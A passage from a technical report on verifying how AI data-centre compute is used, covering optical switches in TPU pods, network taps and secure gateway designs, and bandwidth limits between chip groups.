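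A switch's speed may hardly matter, because a training run of weeks or months would need a prohibited configuration for much of that time. The sampling table supports this. An operator who used an undeclared configuration for only 1% of a 90-day period would gain less than a day of computing, and hourly snapshots would almost certainly reveal it.

This holds only if the checks are unpredictable. A training run can save its state, stop and continue later, as Google's jobs already do around failures and maintenance, so an announced inspection would show little more than the topology on that day.

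The argument also depends on a long run needing its links for most of its duration. Some training methods communicate much less often. If two groups of chips needed a connection for only 10 seconds in every hour, the connection would exist 0.28% of the time. Three hundred snapshots over 90 days would have a 57% chance of catching it, and taking one snapshot at a random time each hour would raise that to 99.8%. Sampling can still work, but the number of snapshots has to reflect both how long the run lasts and how briefly it might need the links.

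How useful a snapshot is also depends on the rule being tested. A snapshot showing a 3,072-chip slice is strong evidence against an operator who declared that no such slice existed. If the rule permits large slices but limits total computation, the verifier needs to know how long each job ran, so job statements or a log would be more useful.

### Fabrics that rewire during a job

Google normally sets a slice's topology once per job, but several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would change a cluster's topology many times while a model trains. *Opus* (Ding and Kataria, 2026) starts from a common design for GPU clusters, in which the GPUs at the same position in every server form a *rail* and connect to one packet switch. It replaces each rail's packet switch with an optical one. GPUs communicate with different partners in different phases of a training step, and the optical switch changes its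 circuits during the short pauses between phases. *Photonic Rails in ML Datacenters* (2025) describes an earlier version of the idea.

Opus lengthened each training step by less than 6.7% with switches that took up to 100 milliseconds to change, and it reduced the network's power use more than 23-fold. These results come from a small hardware testbed, emulation with up to 64 GPUs and simulations with up to 2,048. The pauses become shorter as clusters grow. In one simulated workload, the median pause fell from 187 milliseconds with 2,048 GPUs to 23.9 milliseconds with 16,384, so larger clusters would need faster switches.

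*MixNet* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) addresses mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the model, so the traffic between GPUs depends on the text and changes from step to step. On 128 GPUs in a production data centre, exchanging data between these parts took 33% to 55% of each step. MixNet measures demand during training and gives more optical circuits to the busiest pairs. The group built a working prototype with 32 GPUs and a Polatis switch. In simulations, MixNet gave 1.2 to 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as a standard packet-switched network, depending on the model and the link speed.

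Rewiring of this kind makes a single snapshot misleading. Suppose four machines, A, B, C and D, each have one pair of fibres on the same switch. The switch connects A to B and C to D, then a tenth of a second later connects A to C and B to D. Any one snapshot shows two separate pairs, but all four machines can work on the same model. The verifier would have to combine many snapshots to determine which machines had been connected over the course of a training step. Counting ports would no longer be enough either, because a chip with six ports could have more than six neighbours within a second.

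Job statements would also have to change, since no circuit would stay in place for long. Opus repeats a predictable cycle, so a statement could list the port maps in the cycle and show that the switches used no others. MixNet's maps cannot be listed in advance, so a log would be the fullest record. The log would still be small enough to store. If a switch changed its map 12 times in each 10-second training step, and each entry took 80 bytes, its log would grow by about 8 megabytes a day. But a MixNet log would also reveal which parts of the model were busiest and when, and an operator may be even less willing to share that than the size of its jobs.

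A standing limit would work at any switching speed, because it restricts which circuits are possible. MixNet's design partly imposes such a limit. Liao and colleagues found that the changing traffic stays within small groups of GPUs, so each optical switch serves only one region. This also suits the hardware, since the fastest switches they list have few ports. A silicon switch that changes in 7 microseconds has 32 ports, while a piezoelectric switch that takes 10 to 25 milliseconds has 576 on each side. But a packet network still connects the regions, so the limit applies only to the optical links.

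*InfiniteHBD* (2025) puts the switching inside the transceivers instead of in a central optical switch. A verifier would therefore need signed reports from a very large number of small plug-in modules, rather than a port map from a few dozen switches. The fibres would form a ring in which each machine can reach only those a few places away. An inspector could check this fixed cabling in the ordinary way, and it would limit which machines the transceivers could connect directly. The paper's simulations used fault records from a cluster of 3,000 GPUs.

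## Network taps in and around a TPU pod

A signed port map shows which chips can exchange data, but not what they send each other. A *network tap*, a device that copies the traffic on a link, could provide some evidence of what they send. The closest published proposal is *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026) by Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Cankaya estimates what taps would cost in different parts of an AI data centre and singles out Google's TPU pods as a hard case.

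In this scheme, each tap hashes the data it copies and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the prover stores the original data. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover must put the matching data into a secure facility. The facility checks the data against the prover's account of its work, for example by rerunning the computation, and reports only whether the two agree.

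### How a tap copies light

The simplest optical tap is a *splitter*, made by fusing two glass fibres so that a fixed share of the light crosses from one to the other. A 90/10 splitter passes 90% of the light onward and sends 10% to the tap's receiver. It contains no electronics and adds practically no delay. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* says that both sides can inspect a splitter with a microscope, but not a chip.

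An *active* tap receives the signal electronically and retransmits it. This adds delay and another part that can fail, but it lets the tap change the timing of the traffic or overwrite parts of it. Copper links need an active tap because an electrical signal at these speeds cannot simply be split. One option is to put a *retimer*, a chip that cleans up and repeats the signal, into the cable. Current retimers each add around 60 nanoseconds of delay, and their manufacturers would have to include an output for the copied data.

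Stock exchanges already use taps to produce evidence for regulators. Cankaya gives the example of Deutsche Börse, which installed 60 tapping devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic. Those taps read ordinary network traffic, though, and nobody seems to have published a test of a tap on the direct links between TPUs.

### What each tap captures, and what it costs

Network engineers call traffic between a site and the outside world *north-south*, and traffic between machines inside the site *east-west*. North-south traffic is small. Cankaya considers a group of 256 NVIDIA H100 chips that produces 385,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. If each token travels in a 250-byte message, the group sends out 0.77 gigabits per second, less than a thousandth of what a single Ironwood chip can exchange with its neighbours. At the same rate per chip, a site with 200,000 H100s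 would send out about 600 gigabits per second.

Cankaya then multiplies this by 100 to allow for other traffic. Handling 60 terabits per second would take about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers at $450 each, or $885,000 in total. That is about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1, a site of that size. The multiplier of 100 is a guess, and Cankaya lists the real mix of traffic at a data centre's edge as an open question.

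| Links with taps | What the taps capture | Estimated cost, as a share of the data centre's | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the site and the outside | Prompts, outputs, administrators' commands | About 0.01% or less | Everything that stays inside |
| Between chips and storage | Training data, model weights, saved states | 0.3–0.5% | Work on data already loaded |
| Between groups of chips | Gradients and other numbers that the groups exchange | About 0.2%, with random sampling | Traffic within a group |
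| Optical links within a group | Numbers that chips exchange while sharing a model | Up to 1.5% | Traffic on copper |

These figures cover only parts, not the guards, seals and inspections needed to ensure no link bypasses the taps. Cankaya based them on NVIDIA systems, so they may not apply to TPU pods.

Storage taps cost more because they would have to keep up with bursts of traffic, for example when a cluster loads a model, even though average traffic is low. Several groups of chips could share hashing hardware if the operator avoided loading data to all of them at once. The lower estimate also assumes that the storage network already has suitable optical links. Replacing transceivers on one set of links would add about $40,000 per group of 256 chips, bringing the total to roughly 0.6–0.8%.

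### Why TPU pods are a hard case

Most optical links use one fibre in each direction. Google's TPU links use a single fibre for both, with a *circulator* at each end that sends outgoing light into the fibre and directs incoming light to the receiver. This halves the number of fibres and OCS ports, but the circulators lose some of the light, and the OCS loses more. Cankaya's main objection is that these losses leave little light for a splitter.

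Two-way traffic does not by itself rule out a splitter. A fused splitter with four ports would send light travelling in opposite directions out of different ports, so a tap could record each direction separately. *Network Performance* (2024), a white paper from Corning, which sells taps, describes a successful test on 100-gigabit links that carried light both ways in each fibre. However, those links used a different wavelength for each direction, while Google uses the same wavelengths for both. Light reflected off a splitter in a Google link would return to the sender's own receiver at the same wavelengths as the incoming data, so the splitter would need very low reflections as well as low loss.

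Splitters also cannot tap the links inside a cube, which are all copper cables or circuit-board traces. An operator could in principle put retimers in the cables, but tapping the traces would mean redesigning the boards. Cankaya's other suggestion for copper is to have the manufacturer add a monitoring output to the switch chip. In a cube, the TPUs do the switching, so Google would have to change the TPU.

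Taps between pods avoid all these difficulties, but they capture traffic only from work that spans several pods. Cankaya warns that a pod of more than 9,000 TPUs could complete a frontier training run without any of its traffic crossing such a tap. These taps would have captured some of the training traffic for Google's largest Gemini models, which used several pods at once. But a slightly smaller run, or one on larger pods such as the TPU 8t's, could fit in one pod.

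### One link budget, worked through

A *link budget* is the amount of light a link can lose before it fails. Engineers measure the losses in decibels (dB), which they can add together. A loss of 3 dB removes half of the light.

The table adds up the losses for a link through a Palomar switch. The switch's loss comes from Google's publications, and the values for the connectors, fibre and splitter come from Cankaya. The number of connectors and the fibre length are assumptions, since Google has not published them for individual links.

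| Part of the link | Loss in dB |
|---|---|
| Optical circuit switch | Up to 2.0 |
| Four connector joints at 0.35 each | 1.4 |
| 100 metres of fibre | 0.04 |
| **Total without a tap** | **3.44** |
| Light diverted by a 90/10 splitter | 0.46 |
| Imperfections in the splitter | Up to 0.2 |
| Two splices to install it | 0.1 |
| **Total with a tap** | **4.2** |

The tap adds 0.76 dB of loss, reducing the light that reaches the far end from 45% to 38%. Molex estimates that a typical link can tolerate 4 to 6 dB of loss, which would leave a margin of −0.2 to 1.8 dB. Cankaya considers a tap feasible if at least 1.5 dB remains and infeasible below 0.5 dB, so this link could fall into either category. The calculation leaves out the circulators because Cankaya gives no figure for their loss. If the link budget does not already allow for them, the case for a splitter is even weaker.

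In a TPU v4 pod, Liu and colleagues measured error rates about a hundred times below the limit. As a rough estimate, the usual formula for a receiver limited by its own electronic noise converts that margin to a little over 1 dB of spare optical power. A 90/10 splitter would use most of it.

A 95/5 splitter would reduce the tap's loss to about 0.5 dB, but it would also halve the light that reaches the tap's receiver. Even with a 90/10 splitter and ordinary 400-gigabit transceivers, Cankaya calculates that the receiver would get between 0.3 dB less and 2.7 dB more light than a good simple detector needs. On links with twice the signalling rate, the light would fall short by 2 to 5 dB, and the tap would need a more sensitive detector or an amplifier. In a TPU pod, a splitter near one end of a link would also get much weaker light from the far end, because that light has already crossed the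 switch and several connectors.

Corning got much better results on ordinary links. It put a 50:50 splitter, which diverts half the light, into links with 13 different 400-gigabit transceivers. All passed, with 4.3 to 9.1 dB of margin. An OCS would use up to 2 dB of that margin, and every link would still work.

The difference comes largely from the transceivers. According to Corning, the industry standard for one common type permits a transmitter as weak as −2.9 dBm (a measure of optical power) and a receiver that needs −5.9 dBm, which guarantees a budget of only 3 dB. A strong transmitter would raise the budget to 9.9 dB with the same receiver. Corning bench-tested new transceivers, most of which probably performed far better than the standard requires.

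A pod's reliability depends on its worst links as well as its typical ones. Cankaya cites measurements by Meta showing that received optical power varies widely across its data centres, with a long tail of weak links, and concludes that even half a decibel of extra loss would measurably raise the failure rate. A full Ironwood pod has 6,912 optical links, and one interrupted link can disrupt a whole training job, so even a small increase in the rate of brief interruptions could be expensive. A trial on a few links could not rule out such an increase.

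### Alternatives to a splitter on every link

The operator could replace the two-way transceivers with ones that use a separate fibre for each direction. This would remove the circulators and their losses, though the switch and connectors would still use most of the optical loss budget. For compute networks in general, Cankaya estimates that suitable transceivers would cost about 0.1% of the data centre's total cost if the operator specified them when ordering, and about 1% if they replaced existing ones. In a TPU pod, the operator would also need twice as many fibres and switch ports, so a v4 pod would need 96 Palomars instead of 48. Faster transceivers might avoid this by carrying the same data over half as many links.

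**Taps at the socket.** Cankaya also suggests putting a retimer between a transceiver and the socket it plugs into. This tap would copy the electrical signal before the transceiver converted it to light, so the circulators and the OCS would not affect it. This is the most speculative of the alternatives, and it would add thousands of active parts to links where even nanoseconds of delay matter.

The verifier could tap all connections into and out of the pod, including those to storage, but not the links between TPUs. In an Ironwood pod, traffic entering or leaving the pod passes through the hosts and their network cards. The taps would record which training data and models the hosts loaded, what instructions they received and what results they sent out.

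The verifier would no longer observe the computation directly. From the taps, it could tell whether the pod was running as one machine or as a hundred only by checking that the declared jobs explained all the traffic. It would still need some evidence about the topology, because taps around a pod are useful only if they cover every link out of it. For example, an inspector would have to confirm that no fibre ran from the switches' spare ports out of the pod.

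Cankaya suggests that for running models, the taps could surround a single group of a few hundred chips. For training, they might have to surround the whole cluster, unless the verifier also tapped the high-speed links between groups.

The last option is to install no taps inside the pod and use only those at the edge of the site and on storage. Cankaya argues that the loss is limited, because traffic between AI chips increasingly runs over copper, which splitters cannot tap. If an agreement concerns what a model does, the edge is probably the best place for taps anyway. But if it limits how many chips may work together, taps at the edge are a poor substitute for port maps and evidence from the chips.

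### The Secure Gateway Device

These alternatives depend heavily on taps that neither side can misuse. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., ICML 2026) describes a design for such a tap, called the Secure Gateway Device. Every link between the data centre and the outside world would pass through such a device, though the work could be split among many, perhaps one per pod.

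Outgoing data would go through these steps:

1. The prover and verifier generate shared random numbers in advance. Each commits to a secret number before either reveals theirs, and the device combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.
2. The device overwrites fields in the packet headers that could carry a hidden message. Padding becomes zeros, and fields that need unpredictable values get the shared random numbers.
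3. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
4. A processor that the verifier trusts hashes the contents of the packets.
5. The hashes leave on a separate fibre, and a splitter on that fibre gives the prover a copy.

The last step removes the need for a chip that both sides trust. The prover has the original data, so it can recompute each hash and confirm that the verifier's processor sent nothing else. Equipment controlled by the prover also retransmits the hashes at regular intervals to prevent the verifier's processor from signaling through their timing. Another splitter lets the verifier check that the prover did not alter the hashes.

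The verifier could check a random sample of the prover's records. If 0.1% of them were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Storage looks affordable. For 100,000 GPUs, under deliberately wasteful assumptions, a year of hashes would take 200 petabytes and the original data about 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives for the original data would cost around €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

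The largest remaining weakness is the models' output text. Rerunning a model on different hardware can give slightly different results, so the verifier has to tolerate small mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves about 0.1 bits per token that the verifier cannot account for. At 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each, that is 40 megabits per second in the worst case. Software that gives the same result every time would remove most of these unaccounted-for bits, and the paper reports that several groups have made progress towards it.

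The device is meant to keep the results of undeclared computation from leaving the data centre unnoticed. It would not prevent the computation itself or help find undeclared chips elsewhere. It also depends on inspectors having ruled out other ways to communicate with the outside.

So far the device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation in Python that processed about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at a data centre's edge typically carries 100 gigabits per second. They point to earlier hardware that rewrote headers at 100 gigabits per second, and expect a small demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

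### An optical switch that works for the verifier

For traffic between groups of chips, Cankaya proposes an optical circuit switch that the verifier controls. A group of 256 GPUs might have 256 links to other groups, with a combined capacity of 204.8 terabits per second, counting both directions. Hashing and storing all that traffic would be impractical, so a splitter on each link sends a copy to a 1×256 switch, which has 256 inputs and one output. The switch connects one randomly chosen input at a time to an FPGA that records a sample.

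Cankaya estimates that the switch would cost $10,000 to $15,000 in volume, based on a retail price of about $5,000 for a version with 64 inputs. An FPGA and other parts would bring the total to about $25,000, or 0.2% of the group's $12 million cost.

The proposed sampling rate is 0.01% of the traffic, or about 20 gigabits per second. This averages less than nine seconds of recording per link per day. That may be enough, because a training run exchanges gradients at every step for weeks, and even one captured set of gradients is practically unique to the data and model that produced it. The prover would label each transfer with its job and training step so the secure facility could rerun that step and compare.

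Cankaya does not apply this design to a TPU pod, but the published cabling gives a rough estimate of its size. Every circuit through the switches joins a + face to a − face, so splitters on the + fibres alone would cover each circuit once. An Ironwood pod has 144 × 48 = 6,912 of these fibres. With a separate output for each direction, the splitters would feed 13,824 inputs, which would take 54 switches with 256 inputs each. The switches alone would cost $540,000 to $810,000 at Cankaya's prices. The design would work only if the links could tolerate the loss of the light that the splitters divert.

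The verifier's switch has its own port map, and both sides would need evidence about it. The verifier needs to know that each input comes from the link named on its label. The two sides could test this by sending a known pattern down each link in turn. In a TPU pod, the verifier would also need the port maps of Google's switches, because a splitter stays attached to one cube's fibre while the chip at the other end changes from job to job.

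The prover needs to know that the verifier is not using the switch to single out the links with the most valuable secrets, or to copy more than the agreed share. This reverses their usual roles, since the verifier operates the switch and the prover checks its claims. A version of the random-number exchange in the Secure Gateway Device could help. The verifier would commit to a secret number, the prover would supply another, and the two together would determine the next link, so the verifier could not steer the choice. The verifier would reveal its number only after taking the sample, so the prover could not predict which link would be chosen. A splitter on the switch's output would let the prover confirm which link the verifier had recorded. The prover would also want optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, so that nothing could travel from the verifier's equipment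 back into the cluster.

Supply may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Cankaya calculates that a worldwide system would need about 390,600 of these switches to cover the equivalent of 100 million H100s, the note's forecast for 2027. The current stock, which the note puts at 15 million, would need only about 58,600. Manufacturers produced around 10,000 optical circuit switches of all kinds in 2023, and the forecast Cankaya uses puts annual production above 50,000 by 2029.

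That forecast already looks too low. The note also cites Cignal AI's projection that the market would exceed $2.5 billion by 2029, but Cignal AI now expects it to reach several billion dollars in 2026. A switch with one output is also much simpler than a Palomar, so these sales figures may be a poor guide to how quickly manufacturers could produce it. Cankaya suggests starting with taps at the edge of each site, adding storage taps within about a year, and introducing sampling between chips over several years.

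### What engineers have tested

*Network Traffic Hashing*, by Amodo, an engineering company that works on AI verification, reports tests of whether the equipment behind a tap could hash data from a 400-gigabit link as fast as it arrived. A server with a 32-core processor could do this for packets of 1,500 bytes or more with some algorithms, but not for packets of 512 bytes or less. A cheaper approach using the encryption hardware on an NVIDIA network card reached at most about 162 gigabits per second because the card's memory was too slow.

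The choice of algorithm affects security as well as speed. The two that performed best, SipHash and AES-GMAC, depend on a secret key, and anyone who knows the key may be able to make two different packets produce the same hash. In the Secure Gateway Device, the prover needs the key because it has to recompute every hash. The verifier could perhaps reveal each key once that key is no longer in use. BLAKE3, which needs no key, kept up only with 9,000-byte packets.

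Using servers for every link in a TPU pod would be impractical. An Ironwood link carries 800 gigabits per second in each direction, so it would need four of Amodo's servers. A full pod's optical links would need 27,648 servers, or twelve for each of the pod's hosts. FPGAs would be much smaller. Cankaya estimates that one costing about $4,000 could hash 400 gigabits per second with less than a quarter of its logic, but Amodo has not yet tested one.

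Amodo's tests also used ordinary Ethernet packets. A tap on the links between TPUs would have to recognise the packets of Google's own protocol, and Google does not appear to have published their format. The contents should still be readable, because Cankaya lists TPUs among the chips that do not encrypt the links between them.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes another Amodo prototype, but this one limits a server tray's bandwidth and does not copy its traffic. Amodo's published hashing tests did not include an optical splitter. Cankaya says Amodo is now studying whether splitters work under realistic conditions at the signalling rates of current AI links. For a TPU pod, realistic conditions would have to include a circulator at each end of the link and an optical circuit switch in the middle.

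## Proposals that fix or limit which chips can work together

A simpler alternative to network taps is to limit how much data the chips can send each other. If an operator divides a cluster into small groups that can barely communicate, each group can still run a finished model for customers, but the groups cannot easily train a new one together. The verifier then has to check the boundaries between groups, but not the data.

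These proposals generally assume that the boundary between groups of chips is physical, such as a slow or missing cable. In a TPU pod, the boundary is a setting in the optical circuit switches, so the operator can join two groups at full speed by moving the switches' mirrors.

### The Fixed Set

Gabriel Kulp, a hardware security researcher, and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 as *Fixed Set*, intended to prevent "many consumer device-chips from being aggregated into a supercomputer" (quoted in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how it might work. Each chip has permission to make fast connections only to other chips in its group, and the group has a very slow connection to everything else. A root of trust protects these permissions. The chips also test for unauthorised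 changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they find one.

A looser version, the *adjustable cap*, lets chips connect to any authorised partner, up to a maximum number. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, which its neighbours check before they exchange data. A regulator could raise or lower the maximum without anyone rebuilding the cluster.

Both versions require choosing which component enforces the rule. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a host processor can detect only its own connections, and a network card or switch receives information only about its direct neighbours. Cluster management software tracks the whole topology, but the operator runs it. They also warn that a few compromised devices could pass combined results between groups, so an attacker would not need to compromise every chip. Chips might also communicate through their hosts if the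 rule covered only the direct links between them.

Repairs are another difficulty because chips in large clusters fail regularly. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how an operator could replace a broken chip in a fixed group without creating a way to add unauthorised ones.

### From special chips to slow cables

Scher and Thiergart developed a version for chips already in use. The operator would arrange them in groups of about 128, with fast links inside each group. Special network equipment would connect each group to the outside through a physical switch with two positions, one allowing about 1 megabit per second and the other about 400 gigabits per second. Inspectors could check the switch's position in person or with security cameras, without access to the operator's code, models or data.

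The limit relies on the difference between what groups send during training and during *inference*, which means running a finished model. In *data-parallel* training, each group has its own copy of the model and processes different text. After each batch, the groups average their *gradients*, the corrections that each copy has computed for the model's parameters. In inference, the groups only receive and send text, and have no need to communicate with each other. Scher and Thiergart estimate the difference using Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters:

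1. At 16 bits per parameter, a set of gradients takes about 810 gigabytes (GB). A batch takes 6.2 seconds, so each group has to send and receive about 131 GB per second.
2. A group of 128 chips running the same model reads at most about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes (KB) per second, about 1.5 million times less.
3. Better training methods might send a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often. That would reduce the training figure to about 13.1 megabytes (MB) per second.
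4. To make even that kind of training about 100 times slower, the limit should be 125 KB per second, which is 1 Mb/s.

The third step reduces the gap between training and inference from a factor of 1.5 million to about 150, and slowing training a hundredfold uses up nearly all of what remains. Scher and Thiergart call the figures illustrative and say that a real limit would require detailed discussions with AI developers.

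Another way to split training is *pipeline parallelism*, in which each group holds some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next group. Between layers, Llama 3.1 represents each token as 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each. Traffic in both directions totals about 31,000 times as much data as the token itself, so a limit set for text would also obstruct this method.

Under the 1 Mb/s limit, loading Llama 3.1 into a group would take about 75 days. The operator would therefore have to move the switch to its fast position from time to time, perhaps once every 48 hours. The verifier would need to know that the operator had used the fast connection only to load a model.

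### A test on four GPUs

Diana Sarbakysh and Art Moskvin experimented with such limits in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, published in July 2026. They rented two machines, each with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs, and connected them by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. Software on each machine recorded that machine's network traffic every 15 seconds and sent the figures to a database, which raised an alert if traffic exceeded a threshold.

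They first ran two ordinary training jobs across all four GPUs, one for Llama 3.1 8B and one for a small mixture-of-experts model. Traffic between the machines averaged 2 to 3 GB per second in both.

The inference jobs used far less bandwidth. A text model produced around 10 KB per second, and an image generator reached about 700 KB per second in bursts while handling one request every two seconds. A video generator communicated less often because each video took longer to compute. On this basis, Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a limit of 1 MB per second, with another alert for more than 2 GB in an hour.

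That limit of 1 megabyte per second is eight times the 1 megabit per second that Scher and Thiergart suggested, and it applies to a machine with two GPUs instead of a group of 128. The image generator's bursts would have exceeded the lower limit more than fivefold. Even the higher limit might be too low for a production system, since Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 GPUs running a large text model could need about 1.4 megabytes per second. A verifier would therefore have to set the limit based on the group's size and workload.

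The experiment also included *DiLoCo*, a method designed to need less communication. Each machine trained its own copy of Llama 3.1 8B for 500 steps, and then the two machines averaged the changes they had made. This reduced the data sent between them from over 10 terabytes to about 100 GB. Most of the time there was no traffic, but each exchange produced a spike of 150 to 200 MB per second, which was far above the threshold and set off the alert.

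Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that the limits withstand DiLoCo, but their result shows only that their monitor detected it. They do not report running DiLoCo with the connection held to 1 MB per second, though they say a hard limit at that level would keep prohibited training from finishing in a reasonable time.

By a rough estimate from their figures, sending 10 terabytes at 1 MB per second would take 116 days, which would effectively stop ordinary training. Sending DiLoCo's 100 GB would take about 28 hours. At 2 to 3 GB per second, the ordinary run must have taken roughly 1 to 1.5 hours, so DiLoCo under the limit would have been about 20 to 30 times slower than ordinary training without the limit. That slowdown is serious but smaller than the hundredfold one Scher and Thiergart wanted, and exchanging updates less often would reduce it.

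The test had other weaknesses, most of which Sarbakysh and Moskvin discuss themselves:

- The monitoring software ran on the prover's own machines, where the prover could easily falsify its reports.
- It covered only the main network card and the PCIe connections, so it would have missed traffic on any other network.
- It could miss bursts shorter than its 15-second sampling interval, although the hourly total would eventually reveal repeated ones.
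- The models and the cluster were small, and the GPUs within each machine communicated about 20 times more slowly than in a typical training system.
- The tests did not include reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, or methods that train only a small part of a model. Both may need much less communication.

Amodo's prototype for limiting a server tray's bandwidth should be harder to falsify because it uses DPUs, which are network cards with their own processors. An independent card could keep enforcing the limit even if the prover altered the host's software, provided the prover could not also alter the card. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the prototype a success, but Amodo does not seem to have published any measurements.

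### Training with less communication

Methods like DiLoCo have improved since the first proposals for a Fixed Set. In Scher and Thiergart's review of early results, a 150-million-parameter model performed about as well when groups exchanged updates every 500 steps as it did with ordinary training. A 1.1-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with exchanges every 125 steps, and worse still with exchanges every 500 steps.

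More recent work relaxes the requirement that all groups wait for each other. In simulations, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) needed orders of magnitude less bandwidth than ordinary data-parallel training, and the paper suggests using the method to combine spare computing power from several regions. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the groups' copies of the model differ slightly, so chips spend less time waiting. In its experiments, models learned about as well as they did with DiLoCo.

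*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects such progress to weaken Fixed Sets quickly, leaving them with modest benefits in the near term. It also points out that many jobs could each comply with the limit on group size but together exceed a limit on total computation. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines the same problem by simulating training across several sites with slow connections.

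One response is to make each group of chips too small to hold a full copy of the model, because DiLoCo normally requires each group to hold one. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes groups of 72 GPUs, the number in one NVIDIA rack. Each group would have 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, enough to run a model with 6 trillion parameters. Training a model ten times larger would need 480 to 960 terabytes, or the memory of 36 to 71 racks, so every training step would have to send data over the slow connections between groups. The design also sends each inference request to a randomly chosen group, which makes it hard for one group to pass intermediate results to another.

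Lucid Computing estimates that these measures would make such a training run at least 350 times less efficient. An AI research tool produced the estimates, and nobody has built or attacked the design. The estimates cover only models much larger than the ones the groups normally run. If each parameter takes 8 to 16 bytes, as the brief assumes, one rack could hold everything needed to train a model of roughly 0.8 to 1.7 trillion parameters.

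The random routing also depends on the topology. If the operator could choose which groups sat behind each router, most of the protection would disappear, so Lucid Computing recommends that auditors control the assignment and change it regularly. They would therefore still need evidence of how the operator had connected the groups.

### A boundary inside a TPU pod

A TPU cube has roughly the size and wiring that a Fixed Set needs, but its links to other cubes far exceed the bandwidth limit. Each cube has 64 permanently wired chips, close to the size of Lucid Computing's groups, and two cubes would make one of Scher and Thiergart's groups of 128. In an Ironwood pod, the 96 fibres leaving each cube can carry 9.6 terabytes per second in each direction, about 77 million times the 1 Mb/s limit.

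Google's software can run the eight cubes described earlier as one slice or two. Joining the two halves creates 128 links between them. The table compares the speed of those links with the proposed limits, using the 810 GB of gradients from the Llama example.

| Connection between groups | Speed in each direction | Time to send 810 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart's limit, for 128 chips | 125 KB per second | 75 days |
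| Limit in the four-GPU test, for 2 GPUs | 1 MB per second | 9 days |
| Lucid Computing's limit, for 72 GPUs | 125 MB per second | 1.8 hours |
| One Ironwood optical link | 100 GB per second | 8 seconds |
| All 128 links between the two halves | 12.8 terabytes per second | 0.06 seconds |

In one second, the 128 links could carry as much data as a 1 Mb/s connection carries in more than three years. A boundary that is closed 99.99% of the time would therefore be almost useless as a bandwidth limit. Random snapshots of the port map work well for detecting a configuration that has to last for days, but they are poorly suited to this rule because the verifier would need evidence that the boundary had never opened.

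The chips could provide some of that evidence by signing a record of how long each of their links had lasted. Joining the halves would first require breaking 128 links inside them, so even a brief change should leave a gap in the record. Ports that had no link to begin with, such as those on an idle spare cube, would show no such gap, so the verifier would need to check them separately.

An optical circuit switch also cannot provide a slow connection, because it has no electronics in the light's path to slow the data down. This matters less in a pod, because requests, answers and model files already pass through the host machines. The operator could block all optical links between groups and apply the bandwidth limit to the hosts' network cards. Both restrictions are necessary, because without the limit on the network cards, the hosts could carry gradients between groups over the data centre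 network.

### Making the boundary hold

The table uses Google's published cabling and failure rates to compare four of the ways an operator could make the boundary between groups harder to cross. Nobody appears to have tried any of them in a pod for this purpose.

| Method | How someone could undo it | Cost in repairs | Cost in scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each cube's fibres | Reconnect them by hand | Spare cubes cannot replace failed ones | No slice larger than 64 chips |
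| Seal or disable ports | Break a seal, or re-enable a port | Someone trusted must reseal ports after repairs | Low for unused ports, as high as removal for the rest |
| Separate switches for each group | Move fibres between switches by hand | Each group needs its own spares | Jobs cannot combine idle cubes from different groups |
| Attested control software | Alter or bypass the software | Spares can change groups with approval | The same, but the verifier can approve new groups |

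**Removing fibres.** Every optical fibre in a pod runs from a cube to a switch, so none runs directly between groups. If two groups share their switches, technicians cannot separate them by unplugging a few fibres and would have to disconnect whole cubes. A disconnected cube would lose the links that close its rows into rings, though technicians could restore those with 48 short fibres between its opposite faces.

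This boundary would be easy to inspect, but the operator would lose most of the benefits of the optical switches. Larger groups with permanent fibres are possible, as in Google's older pods, but they would be vulnerable to failures. At the rate Zu and colleagues report for TPU v4, a fixed group of eight cubes would have a host failure about every ten days. A job can now restart on a spare cube, but in a fixed group it would have to wait for the repair or continue on fewer chips.

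**Sealing or disabling ports.** Seals are most useful on ports that should stay empty, such as a switch's spares. They cannot separate two groups of chips that both need the switch, because each group's ports must stay in use. An operator could instead disable ports on the chips, and the chips could sign a statement that the ports were off. That would avoid sending a technician, but a command could presumably turn them back on, so the evidence would depend on the chips' firmware.

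**Separate switches.** The operator could connect each group to its own set of switches, with no fibre between the sets. Then no mirror movement could join the groups, but the operator could still rearrange the cubes within each one. In principle, a v4 pod would need no extra switches. Each group of 32 cubes could have its own 24 switches, with four fibres from each cube to each switch instead of two, so the number of fibres per switch would stay the same. A failed switch would affect twice as large a share of its own group's optical links, but none of the other group's.

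Inspection would also be simpler. The inspector would only need to check that each fibre led to the right set of switches, not which port it used, and the operator could keep its port maps private. But the inspection would have to be thorough, because a single fibre on the wrong switch could create a 100 GB per second link between the groups.

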